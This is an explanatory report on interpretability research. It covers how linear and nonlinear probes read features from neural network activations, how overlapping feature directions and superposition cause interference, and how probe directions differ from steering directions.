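# Overlapping feature directions and representations that look linear to one probe and nonlinear to another

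## Features, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the activation vector, and passes it on. These numbers get whatever meaning they have from training, not from engineers, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, have to find out which properties of the input an activation vector carries and in what form. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, which predicts one chosen property from a weighted sum of the numbers. Linear probes work often enough that much later research assumes they will. But a weighted sum that recovers a property in one study can fail in another study of the same network, where only a more flexible probe succeeds, or none does. This is partly because a layer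 can store more properties than it has numbers, so a probe for one property also picks up traces of others. The rest of the explanation is how researchers choose the property, the probe and the data.

### Activation vectors as sums of features

A feature is a property of the input that may be absent, present or present to some degree, such as "mentions a cat" or "has a happy tone". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text. Under this definition, a feature exists whether or not any network stores it.

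Take a layer with only two numbers and a set of texts with two features, "cat" and "happy", each either 0 or 1. Suppose that a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and a happy tone adds (0.6, 0.8). A gloomy text about a cat then produces (1, 0), and a cheerful one about a cat produces (1.6, 0.8). In general,

f = z_cat · a_cat + z_happy · a_happy, or in short f = Az,

where f is the activation vector, z is the list of feature values, and A is the matrix whose columns are the vectors a_cat and a_happy. These columns are the representation vectors, or feature directions. A real layer has d numbers, often thousands, and m features, and A then has d rows and m columns.

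Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularized this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They note that the features are almost certainly complicated functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to activations is a weighted sum. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

### Two claims under one name

The idea goes by the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Not all of them mean the same thing by it. Garg and colleagues separate two claims:

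- Linear representation: the activation vector is a sum of representation vectors, each scaled by its feature's value. This is f = Az.
- Linear accessibility: for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · f, the weighted sum of the activations with the entries of bᵢ as weights, comes within a stated error ε of the feature's value zᵢ, for every input in a stated set.

Linear representation concerns how the activation vector is built, and linear accessibility concerns what a weighted sum can recover from it. Elhage and colleagues treated accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction. Garg and colleagues prove that accessibility requires additional width. If up to k features are active at once, the width that guarantees recovery by weighted sums grows roughly with the square of k, while a width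 roughly proportional to k is enough for a nonlinear method. A feature can also be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. If a layer stores a graded feature z as the pair (z, z²), its activations trace a curve as z varies, so no single representation vector describes the feature (unless z² counts as a second feature), yet the weights (1, 0) read z exactly.

The two claims also involve two different vectors. In the example, reading "cat" along its own representation vector, (1, 0), gives 1.6 instead of 1 for the cheerful cat text, because the happy tone adds 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and it is also correct for the other three combinations. The direction that a feature adds is therefore not the same as the direction that best reads it, and this has caused some confusion in practice. A sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activation vectors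 from a few active directions out of a large learned set, has one set of weights for reading and another for rebuilding, and researchers have wondered which set contains the "true" features. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has both a probe vector and a representation vector.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) had earlier tied linearity to two separate activities, measuring a concept with a probe and steering, which changes the network's behaviour by adding a representation vector to its activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that probe and representation vectors should not be swapped, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers, because they change differently when the activations are rescaled. Suppose the second number in the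 example doubles and the next layer halves its weight on that number, so that the network as a whole computes what it did before. The representation vector for "happy" becomes (0.6, 1.6), while the probe vector for "cat" becomes (1, −0.375). The probe's reading stays at 1, but the cosine between the two representation vectors, a standard measure of how closely two directions align, falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. Yao and colleagues find that angles have no fixed meaning for the query and key vectors, which a network compares to decide which words bear on which, because many rescalings there leave the output unchanged. Those rescalings don't affect the main stream of activations between layers, so they give no reason to distrust angles there.

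### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs inputs with known feature values through the network and records the activation vector at one layer and one position in the text. The researcher then fits the weights and constant that best predict the feature, using logistic regression for a yes-or-no feature or least squares for a graded one. A cruder variant skips this step and sets the weights to the average activation vector with the feature minus the average without it. Either way, the score that matters is the one on inputs not used for fitting, since a probe with thousands of weights can overfit its training examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method.

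A nonlinear probe follows the same steps but uses a more flexible formula, which may include squares and products of the activations or be a small neural network. A typical example, from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), has a single hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Training penalizes large weights and stops early based on results from a tenth of the data, which is set aside for this purpose.

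Three scores recur in this literature, and they can give very different verdicts on one and the same probe.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. Computing it requires a threshold above which a reading counts as a "yes", such as the 0.5 used in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). Chance accuracy is 0.5 when half the inputs have the feature. When only one input in ten has it, a probe that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of 0.9, so accuracy means little without the share of inputs that have the feature.

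AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen input without it. It needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5 whatever the proportion of inputs with the feature. A value below 0.5 means that inputs with the feature tend to get lower readings than inputs without it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten linear probes that predict whether a language model will emit a particular marker. One probe reached 0.931 on a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks but fell below 0.5 on a collection of user conversations, and its median over four benchmarks was 0.485.

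R-squared (R²) applies to the feature's value instead of its presence. It is one minus the probe's average squared error divided by the variance of the feature:

R² = 1 − E[(z − ẑ)²] / Var(z),

where ẑ is the probe's prediction. Perfect recovery gives 1. A constant guess at the feature's average gives 0, which is the chance value, and a probe that does worse than this guess gets a negative score.

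In the earlier "cat" example, with the four kinds of text equally common, the reading along (1, 0) is 0 or 0.6 for texts without a cat and 1 or 1.6 for texts with one. Every cat text has a higher reading than every other text, so the AUC is 1. Accuracy is 1 with a threshold of 0.8 but only 0.75 with a threshold of 0.5, which misclassifies cheerful texts without a cat as cat texts. R² is 0.28, because the error of 0.6 on every cheerful text is large relative to the variance of a feature that is always 0 or 1. A researcher who reports AUC would be right to call this feature perfectly readable along (1, 0), and one who requires an R² of 0.9 would also be right to say that this probe fails to recover it.

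In direct comparisons, nonlinear probes have usually done little better than linear ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using a small network instead of a linear probe raised the mean AUC from 0.741 to 0.763 over four models and four styles of medical text, and the two probes' confidence intervals were clearly separated in only one of sixteen cases. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe at 19 layers of models that process speech. The nonlinear probe was on average one percentage point less accurate, and at no layer was it more than 0.4 points better. The paper concludes that the linear probe recovers nearly as much as any probe could. That seems a little too strong. A network with a hidden layer can closely imitate a weighted sum, so if it scores lower than a linear probe, it was probably fitted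 badly, and its score is poor evidence of the most a probe could recover. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports larger shortfalls of this kind and attributes them to overfitting on small, imbalanced samples.

### Superposition and interference

A layer with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than d features, some of their representation vectors must overlap. A layer is in superposition when it stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions. The features must be recoverable because any layer can be assigned more vectors than it has dimensions, but the vectors are useful only if some method can get the feature values back. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) turns this into a two-part test. Each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other,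 and a single decoder must recover every feature to a chosen R². The test does not require more features than dimensions, so "cat" and "happy" would pass it, even though they are not in superposition under the stricter definition above.

The cost of overlap is interference. Under f = Az, the reading of feature i splits into two parts,

bᵢ · f = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum over all other features j of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ).

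The first part is the signal. The second is the interference, the contribution of other active features, which can raise or lower the reading depending on its sign. Interference depends on both the probe vector and the representation vectors. For example, "happy" contributes 0.6 to the reading of "cat" along (1, 0) and nothing along (1, −0.75). If there is a third feature in the same plane, no probe with two weights can cancel two different directions and still respond to "cat". Interference also depends on which features are active together. In small simulated networks, Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were rarely active. When features were always active, the networks represented only the most important few.

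Polysemantic neurons, which are single entries of the activation vector that respond to several unrelated features, do not prove superposition, although people often infer it from them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features. But these are still two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles, so reading along either one picks up nothing of the other. The opposite rotation restores the original layout. The neurons look mixed only because the features do not line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some parts of a network, such as word embeddings, nothing singles out the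 axes, so one should not expect features to line up with them.

Evidence from trained language models has the same gap. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts. Superposition would produce this pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues interpreted it as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer holds more features than it has neurons.

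Two more expressions are useful shorthand, although neither is standard. "Entangled directions" are feature directions that overlap, so that reading or moving along one also partly reads or moves along the other. The directions for "cat" and "happy" in the first example are entangled, even with only two features in two dimensions. "High-interference superposition" is superposition in which the interference is comparable in size to the signal. Suppose a layer's directions overlap by 0.01 and each feature has a signal of 1. Five other active features can then add at most 0.05 to a reading, while a hundred whose contributions all have the same sign add as much as the signal. Interference in the same layer can therefore be low on one input and high on another.

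### How two probes can disagree

Lee and colleagues argue that whether a feature is linearly represented can be answered only for a specified model, layer, feature, dataset, error measure and tolerance. Two probes on the same network can therefore give opposite results and both be correct about what they measured. The probes may differ in form, as when one computes a weighted sum and the other has hidden units. They may also predict different variables. In a network that plays the board game Othello, a linear probe predicts poorly whether a disc is black or white, but very well whether it belongs to the player about to move. The probes may be tested on different data. Lee and colleagues cite a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in an early test by addition and subtraction, but under 30% in a larger one. Finally, the probes may be applied to different layers. Alain and Bengio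 found that linear separability rose steadily with depth, whereas several of the language-model studies surveyed by Lee and colleagues found that linear probes performed best around the middle of the network.

Overlap between feature directions can add to any of these differences, because the interference in a reading depends on the probe vector and on which features are active in the data. When one probe reads a feature with a linear rule and another finds no such rule, the question is which of these causes is responsible and what observation would distinguish them.

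## Overlapping directions and the probe that separates them

Overlap does not by itself make a feature nonlinear, though it is an obvious possible explanation when a linear probe fails. Even if two features have directions only a few degrees apart, a weighted sum can still read each of them exactly. However, overlap moves the correct probe vector away from the representation vector and makes it more sensitive to noise. Methods for fitting a direction can then give quite different results, even though they often agree when features don't overlap.

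### Two directions at a cosine of 0.5

Take two features with values z₁ and z₂, whose representation vectors a₁ and a₂ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, so that they are 60 degrees apart. In coordinates, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The activation vector is f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, and reading it along a₁ gives

a₁ · f = z₁ + 0.5 z₂.

A probe vector that ignores the second feature has to be orthogonal (at right angles) to a₂. Subtracting from a₁ its component along a₂ gives a₁ − c a₂, where c is the cosine. The product of this vector with a₂ is c − c = 0, and its product with a₁ is 1 − c². Dividing by 1 − c² puts the reading on the right scale:

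b₁ = (a₁ − c a₂) / (1 − c²).

For c = 0.5, b₁ is (1, −0.58), and b₁ · f = z₁ for any values of z₁ and z₂. Swapping the indices gives the probe vector for the second feature. The same approach works for any number of features, provided that no representation vector is a weighted sum of the others. This condition fails when two features share an axis or when there are more features than dimensions.

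The vector a₁ − c a₂ has length √(1 − c²), so b₁ has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. The length matters because activations also vary for reasons unrelated to either feature. If this variation adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the noise in the reading has standard deviation σ times the length of the probe vector.

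Suppose that σ is 0.2, the noise is Gaussian, and each feature is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other. With a threshold of 0.5, b₁ then misclassifies 1.5% of inputs at a cosine of 0.5 and 22% at 0.95, compared with 0.6% for orthogonal directions. At 0.95, a probe fitted to the data would do better than b₁ by leaving some of the interference in place. For example, a vector of length 1.7 whose output is z₁ + 0.52 z₂ plus noise misclassifies only 13% with a threshold of 0.76. The best possible classifier, linear or nonlinear, still misclassifies 11%. Strong overlap combined with noise therefore makes every probe less accurate, and in this case a nonlinear probe gains only about two percentage points over a linear one. A much larger gap between the two suggests some other cause.

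Without noise, b₁ recovers z₁ exactly even when the inner product of the two feature directions is 0.95. Cain (2026) writes in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that recovering the active features depends on small off-diagonal entries in the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of feature directions. This is true when features are read along the representation vectors themselves.

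Trained networks can also work well with strongly overlapping directions. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained small networks that process graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges). They fitted linear probes for four features, which were whether a node lies on a ring of three, four, five or six nodes. Depending on the network's design, between 41% and 88% of training runs produced at least one pair of probe vectors with a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value, and some of these networks still performed their task with high accuracy. The layer had 16 dimensions for four features, so lack of room does not explain the overlap. Pertl and colleagues attribute it to how such networks pass information along edges, since detectors for rings of similar size draw on many of the same short paths. They suggest that later steps use the small differences that remain.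 The two-feature algebra shows this is possible, but they did not test it directly.

### Nearly parallel directions for many features

With two features, the cosine between the probe vectors is −c, so the probe vectors overlap strongly exactly when the representation vectors do. With many features, the two sets of vectors are less tightly linked. Garg and colleagues prove in Proposition 9 that all the representation vectors can be nearly parallel to each other, and so can all the probe vectors, while weighted sums still recover every feature to within a chosen error.

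Their construction starts from unit vectors c₁, …, c_m, one for each feature, and two further unit vectors a\* and b\*, all of them nearly orthogonal to one another. It then adds a shared vector to each set:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

The response of probe i to feature j is

bᵢ · aⱼ = cᵢ · cⱼ + λ(cᵢ · a\*) + λ(b\* · cⱼ) + λ²(b\* · a\*).

The last three terms are small because they are products of nearly orthogonal vectors. The first is 1 when i and j are the same feature and close to 0 otherwise. So each probe responds to its own feature and barely to the others. But any two representation vectors share the large component λa\*, so their cosine is about λ²/(1 + λ²), which is 0.9 when λ = 3. For the same λ, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

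The shared component adds λ(z₁ + … + z_m)a\* to the activation vector. Its size depends only on the sum of the feature values, and it does not affect the probes' readings because every probe vector is orthogonal to a\*. The cᵢ distinguish the features from one another, so probing with cᵢ alone would work equally well. The probe vectors include b\* only to show that they can be nearly parallel too. Accurate reading requires a feature's representation vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' *probe* vectors, but not necessarily to their representation vectors.

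The construction uses long vectors. With λ = 3, every aᵢ and bᵢ has a length of about 3.2. Shrinking the representation vectors to length 1 would require probe vectors of length 10, or 3.2 for probes that leave out b\*, and noise in the readings would grow with probe length. The width the proof requires also contains a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 when λ = 3, but the width grows with the number of features, stored or active, at the same rate as for nearly orthogonal directions.

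Proposition 11 shows what happens when the lengths are limited. Suppose that no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and that every reading is accurate to within ε. Since bᵢ · aᵢ must then be at least 1 − ε, the cosine between the two is at least (1 − ε)/γ². For γ close to 1 and small ε, a feature's probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector. Because the probe vector is also nearly orthogonal to every other feature's representation vector, the representation vectors have to be nearly orthogonal to one another. Formally, the cosine between any two of them is at most

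εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

The strength of this result depends heavily on the limit γ. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.15 for γ = 1 but 0.79 for γ = 1.25, and at the lengths used in the construction it exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. Accurate linear reading therefore implies the common picture of one direction per feature, with unrelated features at right angles, only if the vectors are also short. Whether the vectors in a trained network are that short has to be measured.

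### What different fitting methods return

In practice, nobody knows a₁ or b₁ in advance, so researchers have to estimate a direction from labelled examples, and different methods produce different vectors.

The simplest is the difference of class means. Averaging f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ over the inputs with feature 1 and over those without it, and subtracting, gives

a₁ + r a₂, where r = E[z₂ | z₁ = 1] − E[z₂ | z₁ = 0].

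If feature 2 is equally common in both classes, r is zero and the method returns a₁, however much the directions overlap. If feature 2 occurs in 80% of the texts with feature 1 and in 30% of those without it, r is 0.5. The method then returns a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.25, 0.43), which is 19 degrees from a₁. Reading along this vector gives 1.25 z₁ + 1.0 z₂, or z₁ + 0.8 z₂ after rescaling, which contains more interference from feature 2 than a reading along a₁. The 0.5a₂ term comes from the correlation between the features and would remain even if their directions were orthogonal. Balancing the dataset so that feature 2 is equally common in both classes would remove the term, but adding more data would not.

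In the two-feature example without noise, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights finds the direction of b₁ instead. When a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, the method converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Inputs lacking feature 1 lie at 0 and a₂, and those with it lie at a₁ and a₁ + a₂. These pairs form two parallel line segments, and the widest gap between them runs at right angles to a₂, which is the direction of b₁. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a similar case, in which true statements differ from false ones along one direction and a second, overlapping feature varies independently of truth. They present this behavior as a weakness of logistic regression because the researcher wanted a₁, but b₁ is the better result for someone who wants to read the feature.

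They propose "mass-mean" probing, which comes in two versions. The plain version reads along the difference of means. The corrected version first multiplies this difference by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together once the difference between the class averages is removed, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. In the example this variation consists of feature 2 and the noise:

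Σ = v a₂a₂ᵀ + σ²I,

where v is the variance of z₂ within a class and I is the identity matrix. Up to scale, the corrected vector is then

a₁ + [r − (c + r) v/(v + σ²)] a₂.

As the noise goes to zero, the bracket goes to −c and the result is again the direction of b₁ for any correlation r. With the percentages above and both classes equally large, v is 0.185. A noise level of 0.2 then gives a₁ − 0.32a₂, whose output after rescaling is z₁ + 0.21z₂. Some interference from feature 2 remains because feature 2 is now evidence for feature 1, and cancelling it completely would add more noise.

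Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected version and logistic regression find the same direction when there is unlimited data and the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In practice, a dataset often has fewer examples than the layer's thousands of dimensions, and the estimated Σ then has no inverse. The covariance also describes one particular dataset, so Marks and Tegmark use the corrected version only when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, and use the plain one elsewhere.

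### Filters for reading, patterns for editing

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier, when they used linear models to decode mental states from recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recording, and a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in the recording. In this report's terms, a probe vector is a filter and a representation vector is a pattern. In their example, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, while someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the most accurate extraction. A large weight in a filter does not show that the signal originates at that point, since the weight may only cancel something else. For example, the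 second weight in b₁ = (1, −0.58) is negative although feature 1 does not affect the second coordinate.

One can convert filters into patterns with the formula

pattern = Σ_f · B · Σ_ẑ⁻¹,

where Σ_f is the covariance of the activations, B holds the probe vectors as columns, and Σ_ẑ is the covariance of their readings. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity* uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to the decisions of a speech decoder. In the two-feature example without noise, applying the formula to b₁ and b₂ together returns a₁ and a₂ exactly. Applying it to b₁ alone returns

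a₁ + [Cov(z₁, z₂)/Var(z₁)] a₂ = a₁ + 0.5a₂,

which is the difference of class means. The conversion therefore recovers the representation vector from a single probe only if the other features are uncorrelated with the one it reads. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, derive the same relation for any number of dimensions: multiplying the corrected probe vector by the covariance of the activations gives back the difference of means, up to scale.

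The table compares the three vectors for the correlated example without noise. Each vector is scaled so that adding it to an activation vector raises z₁ by 1.

| Vector | Reading along it, rescaled | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation vector, a₁ | z₁ + 0.5 z₂ | z₁ rises by 1 |
| Difference of means, a₁ + 0.5a₂ | z₁ + 0.8 z₂ | z₁ rises by 1, z₂ rises by 0.5 |
| Probe vector, a₁ − 0.5a₂ | z₁ | z₁ rises by 1, z₂ falls by 0.5 |

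The probe vector is the best of the three for reading a feature, but the representation vector is the best for editing one, because f + a₁ is exactly the activation vector of an input with more of feature 1 and the same amount of feature 2. Adding the probe vector also removes some of feature 2. This removal doesn't affect a later layer that reads feature 1 with b₁, but it weakens the edit for a layer that reads along a₁. That layer's reading rises by only 1 − c², which is 0.75 at a cosine of 0.5 and about 0.1 at 0.95.

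Experiments on language models mostly support this. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to true and false statements about cities, then added or subtracted those directions while the model judged statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 for making false statements count as true and 0.90 for the opposite. Logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19, though the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly disappeared, with scores of 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

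The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means because it received a larger edit. Each edit was just large enough to make the probe's output for the average false statement match its output for the average true one. For a probe vector at an angle to the difference of means, the required edit is shorter by a factor equal to the cosine of that angle. The logistic direction may therefore have had a weaker effect partly because its edit was smaller.

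Sadeghi and Becker remove this difficulty by scaling every push so that it changes a model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also test a whole range of directions,

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means),

which runs from the corrected probe vector at small λ to the plain difference of means at large λ. In three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension within a class. There the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98, whereas the plain difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that value, much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at the lower λ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. A simple model in which only the part of a push along the difference of means has any effect predicted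 the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. The two-feature example suggests a possible reason. With correlated features and no noise, setting λ to 0.185 makes the formula return a₁ itself, without the extra 0.5a₂. However, Sadeghi and Becker had used different texts for probing and steering. When they used the same texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models, though the general separation between reading and steering remained in all three. Their advice to check how well a probe direction steers before reusing it seems sound, especially since steering has side effects.

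### Angles depend on the inner product

The cosine of 0.5 depends on the coordinates as well as the two features. In the "cat" and "happy" example, doubling one coordinate and halving the weight on it changed a cosine but not the network's output. The same generally happens with any invertible matrix D if we replace f with Df and multiply the weights applied to it by D⁻¹. Cain calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a choice of description that has no observable consequences. Computing ordinary cosines after applying D is equivalent to replacing the inner product u · v with uᵀDᵀDv in the original coordinates.

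To see how large the effect can be, Cain inserted such matrices into trained image classifiers and corrected the next layer to match. The predictions on every test image stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a small network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a network for colour photographs. These cosines compare activation vectors rather than feature directions, but the same algebra applies to both.

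In the two-feature example, the choice of D can make the cosine any value strictly between −1 and 1. The cosine is 0 if D maps a₁ and a₂ to the coordinate axes. A common alternative is whitening, which rescales the activations so that their variance is equal in every direction. In the example where z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.5, whitening changes the cosine from 0.5 to −0.5. When there are as many features as dimensions and no noise, the whitened cosine between two features depends only on how the features vary together, not on the original geometry.

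This freedom is greatest when everything that reads the layer is linear. Many language models divide the activation vector by its length between layers. Rotating the activations doesn't affect this step, but stretching them does, so the network narrows down the coordinates in these models. The researcher still has to decide which inner product suits the question. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

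Park and colleagues made one such choice explicitly. They consider two kinds of vector at the end of a language model, the activation vector of the context and the output vector of each possible next token. The product of the two determines how likely that token is. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman. A "causal inner product" is one that makes such concepts orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it by whitening with the covariance of the output vectors, and takes values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. This inference depends on that covariance being the right one to use, because a different inner product would be zero for different pairs of concepts.

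The causal inner product also converts the direction used to measure a concept, which lies among the output vectors, into the direction among the context vectors that steers the model (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as an invertible change of coordinates that places both kinds of vector in one space. The step resembles the formula of Haufe and colleagues, which also uses a covariance matrix to convert one kind of vector into the other. But Haufe's matrix is computed from activations over a dataset, while the causal inner product uses the covariance of output vectors over a vocabulary, so the two methods need not produce the same steering direction.

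A reported cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coordinates and the kind of vector. If two features have orthogonal representation vectors and a correlation of 0.5, their difference-of-means directions have a cosine of about 0.8, while the probe vectors that separate them are orthogonal. A researcher who computes only the difference-of-means cosine might conclude that the network represents the two features in almost the same direction. A high cosine may also come from a component that all the directions share, like the shared vector in the construction of Garg and colleagues. Comparing the cosine with those of many other pairs in the same layer helps to detect such a component.

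If the vectors are representation vectors, their cosine in the original coordinates shows how much a reading along one picks up from the other, but not whether a better linear probe exists. That depends on the angle between them after the activations are rescaled so that the noise is equal in all directions, because this angle determines how much noise the separating probe picks up. An angle of a few degrees in the original coordinates can be harmless if there is little noise in the direction that distinguishes the two features, while a much wider angle can be a problem if most of the noise lies in that direction.

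## Many active features and the limits of linear readout

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, a probe vector generally cannot respond to its own feature and cancel all the others, so linear readings contain some interference. How much harm the interference does depends on how many features are active at once, how the researcher scores the probe, and whether the probe must work on every input or only on most.

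### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example is a layer with a single number, in which two features have opposite signs:

f = z₁ − z₂.

Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Then f is 1 when only feature 1 is active, −1 when only feature 2 is active, and 0 when both or neither are.

A linear decoder predicts z₁ as wf + c, for some weight w and constant c. Write v for the variance of each feature, which is p(1 − p). Because the features are independent, Var(f) = 2v and Cov(z₁, f) = v. The weight with the smallest squared error is v/2v = 1/2, and it explains a share of the variance equal to

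R² = Cov(z₁, f)² / (Var(z₁) · Var(f)) = v² / (v · 2v) = 1/2.

The probability p cancels, so no linear decoder explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. The best prediction, p + f/2, gives f a weight of 1/2 because a weight of 1 would suit inputs with only feature 1 but would give −1 for inputs with only feature 2, where the correct value is 0.

A ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, avoids this compromise. ReLU(f) reads feature 1 and ReLU(−f) reads feature 2, and both readings are correct unless both features are active. In that case f is 0 and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability p² and costs a squared error of 1 per feature, so

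R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.05 this is 0.95, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. Above p = 1/3, the features are active together so often that the linear decoder does better.

Shi and colleagues work through this example and conclude that a low score for a linear probe need not mean that the feature is absent. This is true of R², but a linear probe can score well on other measures. To detect whether feature 1 is present, a researcher can apply a threshold of 0.5 to f. The threshold does the same job as the ReLU, so this linear classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU decoder, all on inputs with both features. At p = 0.05 its accuracy is 0.9975 (always answering "no" would give 0.95), and its AUC is about 0.98. The half of the variance that a linear decoder cannot explain is therefore a much bigger problem for recovering a feature's value than for detecting the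 feature.

### Opposite pairs and polytopes

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in trained networks in 2022. Their toy model uses a matrix A to compress a vector z of synthetic features into a few numbers, then reconstructs it as ReLU(AᵀAz + c), where c contains one constant per feature. As the features became rarer, the network first stored extra features in "antipodal" pairs, whose representation vectors point in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

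Their explanation starts from inputs with a single active feature, which matter most when features are rare. On such an input, the active feature contributes negatively to the reading of the feature stored in the opposite direction, and the ReLU removes this contribution without adding error. A negative constant can remove small positive contributions, but it also lowers the correct readings, and the trained networks compensate with longer representation vectors. In the two-feature example, a network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores both as an opposite pair has an expected squared error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half.

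With 400 features and 30 dimensions, more elaborate shapes appeared. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has. For representation vectors of length 1, this fraction is

Dᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has D = 1, and one in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Many features had values close to 2/3, 3/4 or 2/5, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these fractions are also the R² of the best linear decoder for each shape. Packing more features into each dimension therefore steadily worsens linear recovery, even where a ReLU still handles single-feature inputs well.

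The triangle also shows what a ReLU cannot do. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU returns the correct values. If two features are active, each has a reading of only 1/2. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation vector for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

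Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues describe a related model with a quadratic objective, in which the features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small polytopes. They also describe other models in which correlated features form clusters and cycles. The toy models are good evidence that training can produce overlapping arrangements suited to a nonlinear decoder, but weak evidence about which arrangements a language model contains.

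### Random directions and false positives

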